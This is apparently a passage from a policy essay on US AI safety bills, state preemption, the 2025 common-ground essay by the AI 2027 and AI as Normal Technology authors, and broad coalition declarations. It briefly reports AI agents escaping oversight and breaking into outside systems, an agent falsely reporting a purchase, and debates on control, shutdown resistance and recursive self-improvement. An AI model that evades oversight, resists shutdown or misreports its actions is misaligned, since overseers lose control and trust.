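Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, joined by Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and others. Its requirements varied with the developer's size. In a summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors still cited avoiding a patchwork of state laws as a reason for uniform national standards.

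Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill. According to Politico's reporting, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have preempted some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reported wide criticism from safety advocates. Amodei had objected that the moratorium was too blunt, so Anthropic could seek more limited preemption without contradicting him. But the draft shows that someone who opposed the moratorium may not oppose the next attempt at preemption.

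### Where the federal bills stand

By early December 2026, the main proposals in Congress would no longer preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them and called this "a remarkable shift". All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

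| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 | Would have blocked enforcement of nearly all AI laws |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Signed; cannot repeal state laws | Lawsuits and threats to broadband money |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026, overtaken by the FRONTIER Act | Would bar laws on AI development for three years |
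| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, much as Marcus and Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023.

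Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of its research, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Some safety advocates fear such research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI produces ever more capable AI. The liability rule addresses a capability skeptic's concern about erratic products. A skeptic who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy might find the research limits pointless but wouldn't necessarily oppose the bill because of them.

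Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who joined her, wanted room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

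None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

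Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The requirements missing from SB 53 included shutdown.

### Marcus and the patchwork

Marcus's position on state laws is less settled than his attack on the moratorium suggests. In August 2024, in his essay defending SB 1047, he wrote that nobody should want a state-by-state patchwork. Nine months later he was defending the states' right to create one. In May 2026 he again treated the patchwork as a problem, in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (2026), written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, and Stephen Henriques. It reports that state legislatures introduced over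 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150.

They offered a test for such bills. Legislators should first replace "AI" with "software" in the text and ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, an attorney general can issue guidance and no new law is needed. Otherwise, legislators should weigh the bill's benefits for safety and national security against its effects on innovation and competition. They should also check that the bill applies to whoever can prevent the harm, that people can't easily evade it, that it can adapt, and that some agency can enforce it.

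Preempting every state AI law failed this test because it would remove needed laws, such as those against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They thought preempting only conflicting compliance rules might pass if a federal minimum served the same purpose as the state laws it replaced.

That condition makes most of Marcus's statements consistent. He has preferred federal law throughout, and he objected to the moratorium because it offered no federal standard. He could dislike a patchwork of state laws and still prefer it to no rules. The Great American AI Act, released three weeks after the article, came closer to meeting his condition because it paired limited preemption with federal audits. He could have opposed the moratorium and accepted a bargain of that kind, which many of his allies against the moratorium rejected.

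The 2026 article differs from his earlier views in other respects. In 2025 he and Hester had praised Colorado's law for its transparency and accountability, but the article approved of the state's decision to remove "onerous audit mandates". It also argued that bills on automated hiring often duplicate existing civil rights law, although elsewhere it listed hiring discrimination among the harms that clearly justify a new law. The article approved of SB 53 only in part. It considered CalCompute the bill's strongest provision, and its main criticism was that the bill put the duties on developers when most of the harm would come during deployment. SB 1047, which Marcus had wanted signed, also put its duties on developers.

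The paper also rejected mandatory government approval of frontier models in the form then under discussion. It argued that this would protect the biggest companies, that people could turn to open-source models instead, and that no agency had the skills to run it. It mentioned that Marcus himself had proposed FDA-style vetting in 2023. A version limited to weapons and hacking abilities would pass the paper's test, but the MONITOR Act's licenses look broader.

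Marcus wrote the article with two other people and may have accepted some compromises. In his newsletter post *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, he said they aimed less to favor any existing bill than to provide a framework for judging the bills. By the autumn he was asking for a recall of AI agents, a much more drastic federal step than anything in the article.

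## The 2025 agreement between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology authors

The alliances over AI bills mostly formed quickly, and their members seldom wrote down what they agreed on. In November 2025, six researchers wrote at length about what they agreed on. Three of them expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, two expected much slower change, and the sixth had brought the others together.

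Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that fears people will lose control of advanced AI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In their detailed scenario, AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year through recursive self-improvement. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

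Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, set out the opposite view twelve days later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades for similar reasons. They also think AI learns slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they couldn't safely learn by trial and error.

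Narayanan and Kapoor are capability skeptics in one sense, because they doubt that bigger language models will soon lead to human-level AI. But they expect AI to eventually automate most of today's mental work, and in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference, "We're not AI skeptics." They are more plainly skeptical about the danger of an AI system turning on its makers.

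### A search for disagreements

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published on November 12, 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop held that July by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

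"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" differ most about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. In 2025 neither camp thought that was likely within two or three years, so they could expect much the same near future while disagreeing "wildly" about what would follow.

The two sides wanted policies that each could support for its own reasons, which Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, rather than a compromise between their theories. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that mixing the two theories risked producing an inconsistent view. The two sides wrote that if they could not achieve even the easy measures, there was little hope for the radical ones.

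### Five points about the future

The first five of the essay's eleven points are mainly forecasts. Two of these concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor thereby accepted that their framework would have failed if that happened. They doubted it would, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory without long experience of the outside world.

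Third, both groups agreed that AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor added that this would be little evidence of whether AI could do the corresponding jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam doesn't test most of what lawyers do. Kokotajlo's group agreed that there was a gap between test scores and job performance but thought it was smaller, and they treated some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.

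Fourth, none of the six would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get lost in the menus, fail to buy the ticket, and falsely report that it had bought it. They also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

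Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted the 2029 forecast "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, so a little new evidence could lead Kokotajlo, at least, to disagree with the forecast.

### Six points about what to do

The other six points are about policy or lead directly to it. The two camps often give different reasons for the same recommendation, a few of which appear only in their separate writings.

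Both camps said that alignment is unsolved and needs more research. They also expected tests to keep missing some misbehavior, so they agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it. Kokotajlo's group still considers alignment essential in the long run, because it expects the other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on those other controls, and they wrote in their 2025 guide that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem "particularly hard". They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a customer advertising shoes from one stealing passwords, so spam filters and secure browsers are needed however well the model behaves.

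Both sides agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions, but their reasons differ, largely because they disagree about alignment. Kokotajlo's group wants to keep power from systems that may be misaligned, but might eventually hand over important decisions if someone could rigorously show that the systems were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on AI's power as the main, lasting defense. They borrow the rule of "least privilege" from computer security, under which a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising machines.

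Both camps also wanted frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They wanted more legal protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults. California had enacted SB 53 six weeks earlier with disclosure and whistleblower rules but no requirement for outside audits, so both camps were asking for more than the state had just passed.

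Marcus could have agreed with either side's reasons for wanting this information. Kokotajlo's group wants it partly because they expect the decisive events to happen inside AI companies, where outsiders would not otherwise see them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI companies with 19th-century steamboat and meatpacking firms, which skimped on safety because customers couldn't judge it, until regulation made them bear the cost. They also want better data on how people use and misuse AI, since they think much of the debate rests on guesses.

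Both sides have reasons to support building technical expertise in government. Officials who can test models may notice an approaching intelligence explosion, which worries Kokotajlo's group. They can also warn hospitals, software companies and others who need to strengthen their defenses, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's concern.

The tenth point, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, might be the hardest for other safety advocates to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor make this spread a central aim because they think the benefits will not arrive without deliberate effort. Kokotajlo's group accepted that ordinary use brings immediate benefits, helps defenders and teaches people about AI's faults. They probably conceded little by agreeing, because they think the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. *AI As Profoundly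 Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sets out this view.

The last point of agreement was that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be bad, and that governments should watch for it. Kokotajlo's group expects automated AI research to cause such an explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data and experience would probably hold it back. But both sides agreed that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee it or prepare. They wanted companies to publish information quickly about capability trends, safety incidents, and the rules they try to build into their models. Someone who considers an intelligence explosion impossible could still support these measures.

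### What they left out

The six did not propose limits on training, licenses for developers, a pause, or restrictions on open models. They also did not mention liability, one of Marcus's reasons for supporting SB 1047. They did not specify fines or how large a company or model must be for the duties to apply. Stix and Maas had warned that agreements across such divides may not commit anyone to anything. The Asterisk essay is more specific than the agreements they warned about, since one can check whether an auditor has tested a model, but legislators would still have to settle many of the questions fought over in California.

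Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay largely explains where the agreement stops. They wanted policy to center on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and they sorted the measures that promote it into four groups. Three of these consist of what they called "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
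- building knowledge and capacity through research, transparency rules and expertise in government
- preparing for particular dangers with early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection

The fourth group of policies includes releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that these would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The joint essay's policies come almost entirely from the first three groups.

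"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with what it calls nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses, export controls or a ban on open models. It questions whether nonproliferation would work, because many organizations already know how to build capable models and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the same limit.

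"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation would do harm even if governments could enforce it. If a few companies supplied all the models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the access needed for much safety research. A society that had relied on restricting access to models would also be badly prepared if somebody stole one. On this view, licensing concentrates the market, and concentrated power is one of the paper's greatest concerns.

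Their objection is partly political. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By their account, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the justifications convinced only people who already accepted the bill's premises.

Safety advocates often respond by estimating the expected loss from a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI because there are no similar past events, as there are for car insurance, and no precise model, as there is in poker. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong. That test favors transparency more than a training limit, which would have large downsides if the feared system was never coming. It also counts against releasing every model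 openly, because nobody can take an open model back if the fears turn out to be justified.

They returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they pointed out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck. They thought open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could at most give a short time to strengthen defenses. They described voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that might help defenders prepare, and saw licenses and limits on open models as much more drastic.

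Others who reject nonproliferation put more emphasis on that short interval. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do. She criticizes open-source advocates who stop at showing that restrictions won't work, because the danger remains.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a practical weakness. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies all to act, and the US government is not good at coordinating them. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. They concluded that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible, but that improvement may take longer than the months they say are available.

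Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenses that can stop a criminal who uses AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching hospital computers, would also help against a misaligned system. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and compare it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, before better measurements settled the matter. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has a more basic objection to this approach, rejecting both the idea that control without alignment is enough and the low priority given to such risks. If an AI system became much better than people at planning and hacking while still inside a company, defenses that stop human criminals might not stop it, and finding this out by observation could be disastrous.

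Some of the federal bills proposed in 2026 include measures outside this agreement. The SAFE AI Act's government testers fit the joint essay's call for expertise and audits, but its limits on how fast models improve go well beyond anything the six agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against measures like the MONITOR Act's licenses.

### The forecasts a year later

One of the shared forecasts failed within about a year. The six had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by December 2026 it had proved major open theorems in mathematics, with varying amounts of human help. Mathematics is an unusual science because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. This makes it somewhat like chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor had always accepted that AI could improve quickly. They expected slower progress where researchers need drug trials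 or experiments on economic policy, but the joint forecast made no exception for mathematics.

The forecast that AI would soon solve existing benchmarks has held up well, since AI has largely solved many that were hard in 2025. It is too early to judge whether AI will reliably book flights in 2029. On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable, as Thompson had also observed. Their theory predicts this, but both camps had expected most people to keep their jobs until at least 2029, so these figures do little to show which theory is right.

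Kokotajlo's group has moved its forecast date for strong AGI both earlier and later. Its forecasts use different milestones, so the dates below are not all directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
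| August 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

For a while, the evidence seemed to support the slower view. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. But programming agents were improving faster than they had expected, so Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They shortened them slightly again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

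The largest change came in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

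They now think AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything may well arrive before 2028, so they no longer hold the shared view that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. The evidence is weaker than this change might suggest. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, all before 2029, when the six had expected the world to look much as it did in 2025.

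Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views much less. In July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework remained correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, he was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

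Both statements came before METR's November estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but it isn't clear what would count as achieving it. Their 2025 essay predicted that the use of AI for AI research would increase gradually, not suddenly. The AI Futures Project replied that its own forecasts were also gradual, but very steep. A speedup of 1.7 times fits either description. The six had promised to keep working on measurements that could distinguish between the two futures, which would have been very useful by late 2026.

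Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not by itself count against their theory, which concerns how slowly those abilities affect society. This is consistent with what they wrote before the mathematical proofs. But it means that the theory is compatible with a great deal of progress in the laboratory, and that people who hold it may be slow to notice if it fails.

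The policy agreement has lasted better than the forecasts. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay still listed transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both camps supported. In November, Lifland and colleagues warned that companies are not on track to align an automated AI researcher, a more urgent version of the joint essay's point about alignment. Their shorter forecasts give them more reason to want the shared measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor never based their support on the forecasts.

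Kokotajlo's group, however, now considers those measures far from enough and wants the industry to pause or slow down. Agreement on the tenth point may also be weakening, since it is easier to welcome the spread of AI through the economy if one expects years of fairly weak systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments in 2025 to be ready to change course on open models and competition if AI's trajectory changed, which leaves them room to revise their own position.

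People with different forecasts can still agree about policy. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. They agreed that even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such percentages, so they would need a different reason to support one.

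The shared measures have made limited progress in Washington. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on them. In June, according to the Hoover Institution, an executive order set up a voluntary system for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators and ruled out using it as a basis for mandatory licenses. Both camps could welcome this system because it helps the government build expertise without restricting who may build AI, though companies can decline to take part.

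METR's report on Anthropic partly addresses the point about secrecy, because an outside evaluator saw internal evidence of faster progress and published its conclusion. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies speed up their own research. A safety advocate might accept that reason, since publishing the methods could accelerate the process the six wanted governments to watch. However, the redaction also leaves everyone else unable to check whether the acceleration is real.

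## Joint declarations by broad coalitions, 2025 and 2026

Six researchers wrote the Asterisk essay together and could revise it until all of them accepted every point. People asked to sign an open letter usually get a finished text that they can only accept or decline, so the drafters decide how much a signer must believe about AI. People and groups that seldom agree on anything else signed three such texts in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the first two and signed the third. FLI is a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014 and organized the March 2023 pause letter.

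| | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Letter to the Senate (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | 33 principles, including the same ban, liability for developers and protection for children | Binding federal standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further |
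| Strongest wording on risk | "potential human extinction" | "catastrophic harm" | "plausibly existential risks" |
| Signers | More than 134,000 people | More than 900 people and 313 organizations | 20 organizations and 5 people |

### The ban on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak joined a call to ban superintelligence, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The call is 30 words long, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The signers want the ban to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction defines superintelligence as AI that would be far better than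 any person at nearly every kind of mental work. It lists worries about jobs, civil liberties and national security before it mentions extinction.

Signing the Statement does not commit anyone to a date for superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away can sign, and may even expect the ban to have no downside in the meantime. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, used this point against the Statement's critics in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argued that the most vocal critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development over that time.

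FLI's press release for the Statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, was less neutral. In it, Hardin (2026) wrote that leading experts thought superintelligence was less than ten years away. A capability skeptic who signed the 30-word Statement could then find their name attached to that forecast.

A skeptic may also think the idea of superintelligence is confused. The AI Futures Project, which disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, summarizes their view as that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Someone with that view might refuse to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, even a harmless one, because the campaign would suggest that somebody was close to building it. A physicist might refuse to campaign for a law against perpetual motion machines for the same reason.

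The signers gave a wide range of reasons. Bengio warned that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that will "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop junkies", a criticism of products already on sale. Russell said the Statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who also signed, had estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. His signature suggests that low expectations for the next decade are compatible with the Statement, though doubting AI's economic effects is not quite the same as doubting its abilities.

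More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, by the Future of Life Institute's count, and the total later passed 134,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the other 95% included people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules.

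The Statement also divided people who fear extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2025 Statement separates people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, from people who want nobody to race for it. A person's attitude to racing is therefore a better predictor of whether they signed than their p(doom) is.

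Dean Ball, who had argued in 2024 that only the federal government should regulate AI models, called the Statement counterproductive. He thought any workable version would need a powerful global authority, and he couldn't see how existing research would continue while everyone waited for proof of safety. Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a child labor law is far easier to enforce. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but researchers don't agree on how to recognize a training run that is about to produce superintelligence. Kokotajlo signed because he considered the Statement "basically common sense", though he conceded that it was not a detailed policy.

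### Thirty-three principles

FLI tried a slower method for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners drafted it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026, according to FLI's March announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

The declaration repeats the superintelligence ban almost word for word and adds many other demands. It calls for off-switches and a ban on AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. It also calls for companies to test chatbots for their effects on suicidal users, and for prosecutors to be able to charge executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It opposes legal personhood for AI.

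The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. The preamble is about people losing their jobs and their say in decisions, and about power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". A signer can accept all of that and still think AI will never be very capable, because an employer can replace workers even with a system that does their jobs badly.

The "Capability Honesty" principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would require companies to describe their systems' "capabilities and limitations" accurately, and another principle would make developers liable for misrepresenting capabilities. These principles seem to suit capability skeptics, since AI hype, which Marcus has criticized for years, would become grounds for a lawsuit. They would also suit safety advocates, who may worry more about a company that plays down what its model can do.

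In a supplemental statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US federation of unions, supported the "spirit" of the Declaration, which would ban AI smarter than everyone. But it added that people must "recognize the limitations that exist for this technology", and that AI could not replace the experience and hands-on work that many jobs require. It also refused to treat the adoption of AI as inevitable.

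In the version from the New Orleans meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit of" the principles. This helps explain how the list can include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mustafa Suleyman, an executive at Microsoft, which is competing to build advanced AI. It also means that a signature doesn't show that the person wants superintelligence banned. The closest to a capability skeptic among the people FLI named at the launch is probably Meredith Whittaker, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims and power who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the messaging service Signal. But Whittaker may have signed for the principles on privacy and monopoly.

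The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body with its own staff and more than 50 member organizations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, a group that wants people to control their own data. Members range from safety groups such as AI Safety Asia to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. They plan to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy, and to help countries other than the US and China cooperate. They also want to build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", but may find it hard to agree on "open", given the bitter fight over open models in California.

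### The letter to the Senate

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate, as the Senate worked on a federal framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. It makes the least drastic demands of the three texts, but it commits its signers to more about AI itself than the other two do.

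The signatories began by citing whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other organizations' systems. They wrote that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

That sentence is in the present tense. The Statement on Superintelligence is about a technology that doesn't exist yet, whereas the Senate letter is about systems that companies already have, including unreleased ones. A signer has to accept that those systems could cause a catastrophe. "Plausibly" is a weaker claim, since a person who puts the chance of an existential disaster at 1% might still call it plausible. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the chance is effectively zero could not honestly sign.

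Consumer Reports, best known for testing cars and appliances, signed this declaration alongside FLI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. So did Public Citizen, a consumer group that Nader founded, and Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and money in politics.

The language has changed since 2024. All three sponsors of SB 1047 are represented among the signatories, one under a newer name (Encode AI) and another through its national organization (Economic Security Project Action). When they campaigned for that bill, they spoke publicly of catastrophic harm and avoided mentioning extinction. Two years later they used the word "existential" to the Senate, and groups with no history of worrying about extinction joined them. The incidents are the most likely reason for the change, and the signatories cited them as their reason for writing.

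Most of the letter would make sense without that word. The signatories complained that companies had released products that endanger users, had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" on public safety. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its own promises. This argument does not depend on a theory of intelligence, and consumer groups have made it about carmakers and drug companies for decades.

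The signatories presented three demands as the minimum for any federal law.

The first is that government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. California's SB 53 would not meet this requirement, because it leaves each company to write its own safety framework. Neither would a federal law that contained only the disclosure rules Kokotajlo had agreed on with Narayanan and Kapoor ten months earlier. Kokotajlo was one of the five individuals who signed the letter, which describes transparency without binding standards as inadequate.

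The second demand is for mandatory audits by independent evaluators, covering both models and their development, before a company deploys a model "both internally and externally". The argument that AI is unreliable now supported audits before internal deployment too, because the summer's agents had broken into outside systems during tests, before any release. Without those incidents, a capability skeptic might have seen little need for internal checks, since a faulty chatbot can't harm customers before it is released.

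Finally, the signatories asked for minimum federal standards that leave states free to add stricter rules. Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", they wrote. This rules out a deal like the Great American AI Act, which offered audits in return for three years of limited preemption. One signatory, Alex Bores, had a stake in the issue because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

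The letter's minimum demands leave out the main causes of several signatories. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us campaign on children and technology, but the letter lists new safety rules for children's chatbots among the "other important measures" that deserve attention. FLI signed even though the letter doesn't mention banning superintelligence. So did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

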